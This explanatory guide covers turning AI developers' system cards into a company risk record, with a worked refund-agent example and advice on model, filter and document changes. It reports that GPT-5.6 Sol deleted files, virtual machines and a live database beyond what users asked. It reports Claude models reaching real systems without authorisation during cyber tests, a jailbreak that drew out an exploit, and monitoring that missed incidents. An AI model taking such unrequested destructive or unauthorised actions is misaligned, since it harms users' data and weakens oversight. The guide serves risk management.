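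The documents a company keeps can also be used as evidence against it. If the insurer has a copy of the Astra card, it has notice that the model sometimes makes unauthorised transactions. If it then lets the agent pay claims without limits or approval, a court or regulator could take the card as showing that the insurer knew of the danger and ignored it.

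## How do the documents become part of an organisation's risk record?

A company that keeps a system card on file also needs to show that it acted on the card's warnings. A risk record helps by listing in writing the risks, evidence, controls, owners and review dates for one use of AI. For each published warning that matters to the product, it includes the resulting test, limit or named person's decision to accept the risk. In July 2026, several software developers lost data after OpenAI published a warning that could have led them to choose safer settings.

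### The files that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, warns near the top that GPT-5.6 went beyond its users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did, although still rarely. In one case inside OpenAI, a user allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol could not find them, so it deleted three others instead without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI advised people to supervise the model on long coding jobs and noted that instructions stressing persistence could make the behaviour worse.

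OpenAI's full *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which followed on 9 July, includes a related test using coding tasks in which a careless agent would overwrite a user's own changes and data. Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding this, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5 and 0.73 for the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful, but it trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them.

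Six days later, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) described three developers' accounts of lost data. Joey Kudish reported that Sol finished its task, began an unrequested cleanup, and deleted files from the home folder. Bruno Lemos reported that Sol ran destructive tests on a live database and emptied the tables. Matt Shumer lost almost every file on a Mac after giving the model full access to it.

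OpenAI confirmed part of this the next day. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement by Thibault Sottiaux, the head of the Codex team, about "a handful of reports" of deleted files. In most of them, the user had turned on full access with neither a sandbox (a closed-off workspace) nor the automatic reviewer of risky commands. Sol tried to point the home folder setting to a temporary folder and deleted the home folder by mistake. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI considers such deletions extremely rare but accepts that they should not happen even with full access. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that the company planned extra safeguards and would steer users towards safer settings.

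The deletions were therefore real, but OpenAI had not predicted this exact fault. It had warned mainly about the model going beyond what the user had authorised, whereas the home-folder deletions apparently happened because the model made a mistake in carrying out a step. OpenAI's explanation also doesn't seem to fit what happened to Lemos's database. Even without knowing the cause in advance, a customer who took the warning seriously had reason to keep the agent in a sandbox, require approval for deletions and store backups out of its reach. Those controls limit the damage from either kind of fault. Kudish had backups and recovered the files.

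### Do customers read the documentation?

Nobody has established whether the three developers had read the card. The large studies of model documentation don't show whether customers in general read the cards either, because they examine what developers write. Chae and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including one by Liang and colleagues from 2024, which found that the sections on bias, risks and limitations are often thin. In their 2026 survey of 500 cards for open-weight models, they searched for words connected with particular risks. They found terms about information security in 288 cards, weapons of mass destruction in 256 and harmful bias in 183. A single passing mention was enough to count, and even so, a company worried about unequal treatment would have found nothing on the subject in most of the cards.

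The survey does offer indirect evidence about whether people read the cards. Downloads had so little connection with the depth of documentation that Chae and colleagues conclude customer demand does not drive it. If many customers chose models for their documentation, the popular ones would probably have more of it. But a company may choose a model for its price and study the card afterwards, so download figures cannot settle the question.

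It is safer for a manager to ask a particular person to read the card and produce something from it, such as a draft of the risk record, than to assume that somebody in the organisation has read it.

### From a card to a decision

The retailer's refund agent, which will read 40,000 emails a month and can refund up to $50 without approval, needs a risk record before it goes live. The retailer can produce one in nine steps.

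1. Define the use. Write down what the agent does, whose data it sees, what it can change, and which model snapshot and access route it uses.
2. Save dated copies of the system card, any earlier cards it relies on, the usage policy and the developer's pages about safeguards.
3. Extract the claims that are relevant to this use, and note where each one appears.
4. Beside each claim, note its conditions, such as the safeguards in place, the choice of test cases and the definition of a failure.
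5. Match the claims to the organisation's own list of risks, and mark the risks for which there is no published evidence.
6. Add the organisation's own test results, and plan tests to fill the gaps.
7. Choose controls, and check that they work.
8. Name an owner for each risk.
9. Accept the residual risk, reduce it further or reject the use. Record who decided, when and why.

The first step is to record which version of a model a product uses, because the model's name may not identify it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card published on 6 August, covers new versions of the models in ChatGPT. From that day, "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to the August version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and the July version in Codex. A record that gave only the name could have linked one version's test results to a product that used the other.

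Saved copies matter because a card can change soon after it is published. OpenAI altered some charts in the GPT-5.6 preview card the day after publication, and issued the full card 12 days after that. The company also warns that a card's figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those in earlier cards. The record should therefore state which card each figure came from.

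When extracting claims, the reader should also look for less flattering results on the same subject. In the GPT-5.6 card, Sol scored a perfect 1.000 against known prompt injection attacks through connectors, which link a model to services such as email. It scored 0.910 against stronger attacks through search and function calling, which lets a model operate other software. Both scores are relevant to a refund agent that reads email and operates a payment system, but a reader in a hurry might copy only the first.

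The list of risks in step five should come from the business. If the retailer starts with the card's table of contents, its record will reflect OpenAI's priorities and leave out mistakes in applying the returns policy, which no card covers. "No published evidence" is a useful entry because it shows the testers where to begin.

An owner needs the power to change the control. The head of payments can lower a refund limit, for example, but a committee that meets monthly can do little about an alert on a Friday night. The person who accepts the residual risk should be someone whose budget would bear the loss, not the project leader. Insurance may not cover that loss. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left significant gaps in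 coverage. The growth rate may reflect a small starting number, but the gaps are reason enough to read the policy before relying on it.

### The fields of a record

| Field | What it contains | Why it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Use | One job, with its users, data and permissions | Evidence about one job may not apply to another |
| Model and route | Snapshot, access route, instructions and tools | A change in any of them can make the evidence out of date |
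| Risk | An event and the harm it would cause | A word such as "hallucination" is too vague to test |
| Published evidence | The claim, the document, its date and the section | A reviewer can find the original |
| Conditions | Safeguards, choice of cases, number of attempts and definition of failure | Readers are less likely to mistake a test score for a forecast |
| Own evidence | The test, its date, the number of cases and the number of failures | It covers the actual product |
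| Estimate | A rate or a worst case, with its range and assumptions | Managers can compare the risk with the benefit |
| Controls | What each control does, and when someone last tested it | An untested control may not work |
| Owner | One person who can change the controls | Somebody acts when there is a problem |
| Residual risk and decision | What could still go wrong, who accepted it and why | A later reviewer can challenge the reasoning |
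| Review | A date, and events that would reopen the entry earlier | The record does not quietly expire |

Risk estimates should be in money, cases or hours wherever possible. Many companies rate risks as high, medium or low, which helps to sort a long list, but two managers can agree that a risk is "medium" while one imagines a loss of $500 and the other $50,000. If nobody knows the figure, the field should contain "unknown", which is more honest than a guess and makes the missing test harder to overlook.

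### Three entries for the refund agent

The test results below are invented, but the published figures come from the tests of Astra described earlier. All three entries are for the same use, snapshot and access route.

| Field | Unauthorised refunds | Instructions hidden in emails | Loss of service through false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | The agent refunds an order that does not qualify, at a cost of up to $50 | An outsider's hidden text makes the agent pay a refund or reveal customer data | A safeguard stops a reply or the whole agent, and customers wait |
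| Published evidence | Unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of OpenAI's office cases with a confirmation policy, and 6.8% without | Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of Gray Swan's scenarios | Astra wrongly refused 4.7% of SecureBio's harmless biology requests |
| Conditions | OpenAI chose tasks that were easy to get wrong | The attacks are older than Astra, and nobody adapted them to it | Few of the retailer's emails concern biology |
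| Own evidence | No wrong refunds in 2,000 random past emails | Skilled testers got one undeserved $40 refund in three days, and no customer data | Safeguards blocked 4 replies in the same 2,000 emails |
| Estimate | At most 60 cases and $3,000 a month, from ordinary mail only | No reliable rate. At worst, $6,000 in refunds before the system stops | About 80 blocked replies a month, or 1,300 unanswered emails for each day of an outage |
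| Controls | $50 limit, one automatic refund per order, weekly checks by staff | Daily refund limit, refunds only to the original card, no access to other customers' orders | Queue for staff, an identifier for each customer, a second model as a fallback |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Head of security | Operations manager |
| Residual risk and decision | The finance director accepts the possible loss | The finance director accepts the refund risk. Any data leak means switching the agent off | The operations director accepts single blocks, but delays the launch until staff have rehearsed an outage |

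For refunds, the retailer uses the upper bound of 0.15% from its own clean run of 2,000 emails. That gives

0.0015 × 40,000 = 60 wrong refunds a month, and 60 × $50 = $3,000.

OpenAI's 4.3% comes from deliberately difficult tasks, so using it instead would have given a meaningless forecast of 1,720 wrong refunds and a loss of up to $86,000. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) suggests that evaluation results in a system card can help an organisation calculate how likely a failure is. That works only if the test cases resemble the organisation's own.

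The bound assumes that the test emails are independent and resemble next month's, that the agent does not change, and that whoever marked the test noticed every wrong refund. If the marker missed a fifth of them, the bound would be 75 cases and $3,750. The money estimate also depends on the payment software enforcing the $50 limit and preventing repeated refunds on the same order. The figure of 60 is an average at the highest plausible rate, so a month at that rate could bring 70 or more cases by chance.

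None of this covers a determined attacker. Last year's customers did not know an AI agent would read their emails, and few were trying to fool one. A fraudster with 500 orders and one wording that works could collect $25,000 in a night without exceeding the $50 limit on any order.

The second entry therefore uses a worst case. Suppose the retailer normally pays about $4,000 a day in automatic refunds and its software stops them all at $6,000. The attacker could take at most $6,000 before the stop, and less if honest customers had already received refunds that day. This works only if refunds stay off until a person has investigated. If the limit reset at midnight, a three-day weekend could cost $18,000. Refunds also have to go back to the card that paid for the order, so that hidden text in one customer's email cannot send money to a stranger. The limit does not protect personal data, which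 is why the agent cannot open other customers' orders.

False blocks affected 4 of 2,000 test emails, which suggests about 80 a month, with a plausible range of roughly 20 to 200. Handling 80 emails at five minutes each would take staff less than seven hours. If a safeguard suspended the whole account, about 1,300 emails would go unanswered each day, which is more than 100 hours of work. Testing separate emails cannot show how often a suspension might happen, so the retailer can only prepare for one. Its staff could switch the agent off for a morning, move the mail to the queue and check whether the second model applies the returns policy correctly.

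### How the procedure fits NIST and ISO standards

Many organisations already follow a general standard for managing AI risks. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, is voluntary and groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies and routines that control how a company uses AI. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets it.

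The ISO standard is stricter about how a company chooses its controls. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* quotes the requirement to select the necessary controls and then compare them with a list in Annex A to check that none is missing. The standard also covers internal audits, management reviews and corrective action, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, a summary of the European version. The nine steps roughly fit both documents as follows.

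| Step | NIST function | Main part of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Define the use | Map | Clause 4 on context, and clause 8.4 on assessing the system's impact |
| Save the documents | Govern | Clause 7 on support, which includes documentation |
| Extract claims, note conditions and match them to risks | Map | Clauses 6.1.2 and 8.2 on assessing risks |
| Add tests | Measure | Clause 8.2, and clause 9 on evaluating performance |
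| Choose controls | Manage | Clauses 6.1.3 and 8.3 on treating risks, with Annex A |
| Name an owner | Govern | Clause 5 on leadership and responsibilities |
| Accept or reject the residual risk | Manage | Clauses 6.1.3 and 8.3 |

A company that uses both NIST's framework and the ISO standard can start from NIST's comparison of the two. For example, the comparison matches planned monitoring and periodic review in the framework with clauses 8.2 to 8.4 of the standard. NIST worked from the final draft of the standard, so the company should check the clause numbers against the published text.

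NIST is also revising its framework. In July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Organisations should therefore record which version they follow. The retailer should keep its test of equal treatment whatever the new version contains, since laws against discrimination still apply.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, like a security certificate, concerns the company and not the product. A buyer who receives one from a software firm should still ask for the product's test results.

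### What a bank does differently

Bank supervisors have much more experience with this kind of record than most regulators, because banks have long used statistical models to price loans and detect fraud. The main US guidance was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 until three federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other texts they withdrew, including a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. A bank's AI policy needs correcting if it still cites SR 11-7 as current.

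The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The issuing agencies expect a bank's general risk management to determine the controls for such tools. As American Banker complains, this leaves banks to work out for themselves how to treat AI agents. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

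Organisations can apply many of the principles for ordinary models to AI agents. Suppose a bank wants an agent to answer customers who dispute a card payment. Under the guidance, the bank would judge a model's importance by its purpose and by how much business depends on it, then examine the important models more rigorously. An agent that drafts replies for staff would need less scrutiny than one that returns money. If a bank has to use a model before it has finished checking it, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. A small, supervised trial of the agent would be consistent with that advice.

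The section on outside suppliers is even more relevant to the bank's problem. The agencies recognise that a vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret, but they consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. The bank should also validate the product, compare its results with real outcomes over time, and document any changes it makes for its own use. A system card helps the bank understand the model's performance and, to a small extent, its design. It contains much less about training data, so the bank should record that gap and ask the developer about it.

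Supplier management extends beyond the model to choosing a supplier, negotiating the contract, monitoring the work and ending the relationship. The same agencies covered these stages in their June 2023 guidance on third-party relationships, and a bank should check for later changes to that guidance too.

Two other ideas in the 2026 guidance would improve almost any risk record. One is "effective challenge", a critical review by experts who are independent of the project and have enough influence to change it. The other is to assess risks together as well as separately. If a bank uses Astra for payment disputes, fraud alerts and staff questions, one faulty update could damage all three services at once, even if the risk recorded for each is acceptable. Someone should be able to search the records by model snapshot and find every product affected.

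The guidance can also cover only part of a product. It covers a conventional statistical model that scores payments for fraud, but not the language model that writes to the customer. A fixed rule that blocks refunds above $50 is not a "model" under the guidance, but the bank still has to test it as software.

### Can software read the record?

Records are easy to search by model snapshot if they use consistent fields, and some researchers want developers' documents to have consistent fields too. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat object that each AI developer arranges its cards differently and writes them for people rather than software to read. They propose a system card that software can process, with an identifier for each known safety hazard, like the CVE identifiers that security teams already use for flaws in ordinary software. The card would also link to an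 AI SBOM, a list of the components in an AI system.

Routine checks would benefit most. Software could compare the snapshot in the retailer's record with the one in use, or alert the owner when a developer corrects a figure. A hospital could use a component list to find every product that contains a particular open-weight model. An organisation with 200 AI products would struggle to do these checks by hand.

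Hazard identifiers are harder to apply to a model's behaviour than to software flaws. A software flaw usually has a known list of affected versions and a repair. Sol's tendency to overwrite a user's work was only somewhat greater than its predecessor's, and no single patch removes such a tendency. Customers could learn from an identifier that the hazard exists, but the record would still need to describe when it occurs and how much damage it could do in a particular product.

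A common format could also make it easier to lose the conditions of a test. Gray Swan's result becomes misleading if software copies "8.5%" without the 15 attempts, the model version, the safeguards and the source of the attacks. Each of these needs its own field, and the software should reject any claim that leaves one blank.

For most organisations, a spreadsheet with fixed columns is enough for now. It can hold the three refund entries, and staff can convert it later if developers agree on a format. Conversion will be easier if the spreadsheet has exact dates, separate fields for numbers and units, and one row for each risk. A large organisation may want a database sooner, but it should first fill in a few records by hand, because the people who use them will find out which fields are missing.

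## How should the record change when models, safeguards and documents change?

A risk record describes a product as it was when approved, but the product can change even if the organisation does nothing. The developer may release a new model, change the model behind an existing name, adjust a filter or correct a document. An incident elsewhere can also cast doubt on the evidence. Few organisations could do a full review after every such event, so the record should state in advance how much work each kind requires.

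### A new model

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, companies that used GPT-5.6 Sol had to decide whether to switch. Enterprise customers had time to test Astra first, because OpenAI left it off in their workspaces until an administrator enabled it.

The benefit of switching from Sol to Astra depended on the work. In OpenAI's results, Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, and Sol scored 18.1%. On BrowseComp, which tests web research, Astra scored 91.5% and Sol 90.4%. A company that mainly used the model for web research could reasonably have stayed with Sol and saved the cost of new tests.

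A company that switches models can't simply replace the old figures in its record with new ones. Suppose the retailer moves its refund agent from Sol to Astra, and the record cites Sol's score of 0.910 on a test of resistance to prompt injection through search and function calling. Astra has no equivalent score, because OpenAI dropped that test as saturated. The owner should mark the old evidence as discontinued and compare the two models on the newer test.

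New models can also behave in new ways. In Codex, Astra can ask a question and continue other work while it waits. If nobody answers, it proceeds on its own assumptions where it judges that appropriate, but it waits for a reply on consequential decisions. A company that runs coding agents overnight should therefore test which decisions Astra treats as consequential.

The retailer should keep the old model in service while it tests both models on the same saved emails. If the new model corrects 14 mistakes and introduces four, it is more accurate overall, but staff should still read the four new mistakes. They may share a cause, such as a misunderstanding of the rule on sale items, that would affect hundreds of customers a month.

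### A silent change behind the same name

The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" had covered two versions of the model since August, and it still did when Astra came out in September. In a footnote to the launch announcement, OpenAI says its Sol scores are for the version in the API, Codex and ChatGPT Work, and that the version in ordinary chat is slightly different. A firm that tried out its instructions in ordinary chat and then built its product on the API would have tested the wrong version. It should have tested through the same access route as its product and logged the model version with every answer.

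The software around a model can change too. At Astra's launch, Codex gained an optional feature that lets the model keep notes during long jobs and search earlier parts of the session. OpenAI planned to make this the default within weeks. The feature will probably help with long jobs, but it could also bring back personal data that a shorter summary would have left out. A company that approved Codex without the feature should set the option explicitly, so that its setup doesn't change when the default does.

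Using a dated model snapshot prevents some of these surprises. OpenAI's announcement gives Astra's API name as "gpt-6-astra", which contains no date, so a customer should ask whether the name will always refer to the same snapshot. A snapshot fixes only the model, so the developer can still change the filters, the monitoring or the customer's right to use the model.

Developers also retire snapshots. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. Cloud hosts can set their own dates, so a customer should check the current terms for its access route. With 60 days' notice, the retailer's month-long supervised trial would leave only a month to choose a replacement, test it and fix any problems, so that work has to start when the notice arrives.

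Customers can look for unannounced changes, such as a host compressing a model to save money, by asking the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used a statistical test of this kind on 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models, and found that the answers from 11 of them differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had released. But in 2025, Will Cai and colleagues found that tests on text alone need many queries and can miss subtle substitutions.

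Llama's weights are public, so the researchers had a trusted copy for comparison. A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic has to compare new answers with ones it saved at the time of approval. Borderline questions are the most useful for this comparison, because a small change in the model can change the answer.

Suppose the approved refund agent sends a certain doubtful claim to staff 70% of the time, according to a large baseline sample. The retailer submits the claim 100 times a week to a test copy. The standard error of the weekly rate is

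√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points.

An alarm set at three standard errors would sound if the rate fell below about 56% or rose above about 84%. If the model changed and the true rate dropped to 50%, the alarm would sound in about nine weeks out of ten. With 20 such questions, chance alone would cause about three false alarms a year. An alarm set at two standard errors would produce roughly one false alarm a week, and staff would soon ignore it.

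An alarm shows that something has changed, which could be the model, a filter or the retailer's own software. The engineers should repeat the questions, check their own recent changes and then ask the supplier. A year without alarms doesn't prove that the model stayed the same, since a change might affect only subjects that the 20 questions don't cover.

### A changed safeguard: the summer of Claude Fable 5

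Customers of Claude Fable 5 experienced three major changes in the model's first two months. Its name stayed the same throughout.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers almost all biology questions |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US export-control directive | Customers around the world lose access |
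| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity filter | More harmless coding requests fail |
| 6 August | Anthropic announces looser biology filters | About 85% fewer biology requests go to an older model |

The suspension followed the discovery of a jailbreak and was unrelated to how most customers used the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had used the jailbreak to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, provide an exploit. The US government responded with export controls on both models and lifted them on 30 June. Anthropic said that its new filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to that technique.

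A software company that returned to Fable 5 on 1 July was therefore using a different product from the one it had approved in June. It should have rerun a sample of ordinary coding tasks and counted the blocks before switching its agents back.

The August change helped most users but made some evidence out of date. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic rewrote the rules its classifier uses to separate permitted questions from restricted ones. Everyday questions about symptoms or lab results now get through far more often. Requests the classifier still blocks go to Claude Opus 5.

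A pharmacy that tested a Fable 5 chatbot in July would have received most of its answers about medicines from Opus 4.8, so its results mainly describe Opus 4.8. After 6 August, Fable 5 answered most of those questions itself, and the pharmacy should have repeated its medical tests even though its own software was unchanged. A virology laboratory had less to gain from the change, because Anthropic still restricts virology and toxicology. The 85% reduction is an average across Anthropic's products, and the laboratory's own reduction could be close to zero.

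### What the suspension means for continuity plans

A second access route would not have helped in June, because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 everywhere. An older Claude model could have served as a backup, since the controls applied only to those two models. But a backup from the same developer fails if the developer suspends the customer's account or has a company-wide outage. For work that cannot stop, the backup should come from another developer or be an open-weight model on the organisation's own machines.

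The backup model needs its own tests and entries in the risk record before an emergency. It can have narrower permissions than the main one. The retailer might let its backup answer questions about deliveries while staff handle all refunds.

Staff alone could not easily cover a break of this length. At 40,000 emails a month, about 25,000 would arrive in 19 days. Handling them at five minutes each would take some 2,100 hours, the work of about 20 full-time employees over the same period. Staff could realistically take over for a morning, but the retailer would need a working backup model for anything much longer.

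Access may also return at different times for different customers. The US government first allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, while other partners, including those abroad, had to wait. A European bank that depends on a restricted model should plan for a longer interruption than an American power company.

### A corrected document

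OpenAI changed the Astra system card on three dates in its first month and recorded the changes in a log at the top.

| Date in 2026 | Change to the card | Action for an affected customer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Explains which alignment tests OpenAI built after training, and expands the limitations | Reword any entry that treats zero failures as proof of reliability |
| 9 September | Rewrites the section on how the model reasons about grading and monitoring, and removes a chart | Note that OpenAI has withdrawn the chart, and keep the saved copy |
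| 22 September | Corrects Astra's HealthBench scores after a misconfiguration | Check whether the new scores would change the decision |
| 22 September | Adds GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and Astra's results on updated alignment tests | Replace any Astra figures used as a stand-in for Sol or Luna |
| 29 September | Adds dots, the always-on agents | Start a separate entry if the organisation uses them |

OpenAI added the results for GPT-6 Sol, Luna and dots to an existing system card, so someone who watched only for new cards would have missed them.

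The HealthBench correction was small and in Astra's favour. OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra 63.4 on HealthBench Professional, and the corrected card gives 64.7. The score for GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 60.5, so Astra's lead grew from 2.9 points to 4.2. A hospital that had chosen Astra over Sol partly for its score needed only to add a dated note with Astra's old and new scores. If the correction had erased the lead, the hospital should have reopened the decision. A hospital that had rejected Astra for missing a minimum score of 64 should also have reopened its decision, because the corrected score meets that minimum.

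Launch announcements can change within hours. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement. Early on the afternoon of 3 September, the announcement gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%. By 5:20 p.m. the figure was 2%, and by the next day it was 4.2% again. A buyer who copied the figure that evening would have recorded less than half the rate that OpenAI later settled on.

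OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, set-up and run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes but wanted developers to report what had changed in the test. Until they do, a customer should save a timestamped copy of the page and check the live page again before approval.

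Revising a document can also change what a rating means. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic judged that its models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Recording only "below threshold" would hide this change, so the record should also include the framework version. Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes to its policy, which had two entries in April 2026.

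### A new incident or finding

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside tester's misconfigured environment left the models connected to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and may have interpreted signs of a real connection as consistent with that. They were also willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

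Two weeks later, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Claude, which Anthropic had asked to review the draft, reported that senior people at the company had argued on both sides.

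Mowshowitz agrees that the uncertainty justifies at least "low", and also raises a concern about how the incidents were found. Anthropic's case for a low risk depends partly on its monitoring catching serious misbehaviour, yet the company found these incidents only when it searched old transcripts after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. That search covered about 141,000 transcripts, but Anthropic discovered in August that it had missed another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and may have stronger hidden abilities.

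Most deploying organisations need only note the new rating, because it concerns catastrophes and is unrelated to how often an agent sends a wrong refund. The incidents are more useful. They involved models without Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Mythos 5 also runs without those safeguards, so the incidents are stronger evidence about Mythos 5 than about Fable 5. An organisation with access to Mythos 5 should have reviewed its agents' network connections immediately.

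Some of Anthropic's advice to outside testers would suit any company that runs agents. Anthropic recommends checking that an agent's environment is sealed before each test, confirming that the task is possible, and phrasing limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if an engineer leaves a connection open by mistake, whereas an agent told "You do not have internet access" may conclude that whatever it reaches is part of a simulation. The retailer could rewrite its agent's instructions in an hour, block outside connections, and then test what the agent does when a refund is impossible.

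In the same risk report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the biological and chemical risk from its models in February, from "very low" to "low". For eleven months, its filters against biological weapons had not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse. A customer with a similar exemption for its own testers should check that the testers' requests are still logged.

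An incident entry should stay open while the developer and others investigate. Anthropic published its initial changes a month after disclosing the first three incidents, and a fuller assessment in September. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) followed on 20 October with an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but they state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. The record should include these conditions beside the review's findings.

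### Triggers for a review

The retailer can respond to a change in four ways. A note is a dated line explaining why the decision stands. A partial retest repeats the tests for the affected risks, and a full review goes through the whole record again. A halt removes a dangerous permission or switches off the product until someone has investigated.

| Trigger | Response | First step |
|---|---|---|
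| The developer releases a model that the organisation does not use | Note | Decide whether the likely gain justifies testing it |
| A corrected figure would not have changed the decision | Note | Record the old and new figures with their dates |
| The developer changes a general risk rating or the definition of a threshold | Note | Check whether the reason applies to this product |
| A corrected figure would have changed the decision | Partial retest | Test that risk on the product itself |
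| A filter or fallback model changes | Partial retest | Repeat the affected subjects and count false blocks |
| The access route or a default setting changes | Partial retest | Check the safeguards, alerts and memory |
| Repeated questions produce unusual answers | Partial retest | Repeat them, then ask the supplier |
| An incident elsewhere involves similar tools or permissions | Partial retest | Try to reproduce the failure safely |
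| The product will use a new model or snapshot | Full review | Keep the approved version in service during tests |
| The agent gains a new power, such as making payments | Full review | Withhold the power until approval |
| The developer announces the model's retirement | Full review | Work back from the retirement date |
| The developer withdraws the model | Halt, then use the backup | Check which jobs stopped halfway |
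| The agent leaks data or exceeds a payment limit | Halt | Remove the permission and save the logs |
| A control or log that the approval depends on stops working | Halt | Switch to human approval |

A halt can cover one action. If the payment limit fails, the agent can still draft replies while staff issue the refunds.

Small changes also add up, so after several partial retests much of the original evidence may describe a product that no longer exists. The retailer could require a full review after every third partial retest and at least once a year. One named person should check the developers' change logs, safeguard pages and retirement notices each week, with a deputy to cover holidays. For customers who buy a finished product, the software firm should make these checks, and its contract should require it to tell them what it finds.

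### Reconstructing a past decision

Suppose a customer complains in March 2027 about a refund that the agent refused on 15 September 2026. By then, the retailer may have changed the model twice and rewritten its returns policy. The reviewer needs to recover the product as it was in September, along with what the retailer knew then. That requires:

- the model snapshot, access route, settings and fallback model in use that day;
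- the agent's instructions, tools, permissions and returns policy, in the versions then in force;
- saved copies of the documents behind the approval, with the date and time of each copy;
- the test cases, the model's full answers, the marks and any changes to the marking rules;
- the logs of the disputed case, including filter notices and the payment record;
- the name of the person who approved the use, the reasons, any objections and the risks that person accepted.

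The record should also include both the date of an event and the date the organisation learned of it. One of the Claude incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August. A manager who approved a Claude product in May could not have considered the incident, but one who renewed the approval in October could. Staff should therefore add corrections below old entries and leave the originals in place.

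Organisations need to keep some of this material for longer than the developer does. The legal minimum for keeping logs may also be shorter than the time a customer has to complain. The full test answers matter most once the developer has retired the model snapshot, because nobody outside the developer can then rerun the tests. A reviewer cannot check a result from a summary that records only "passed".
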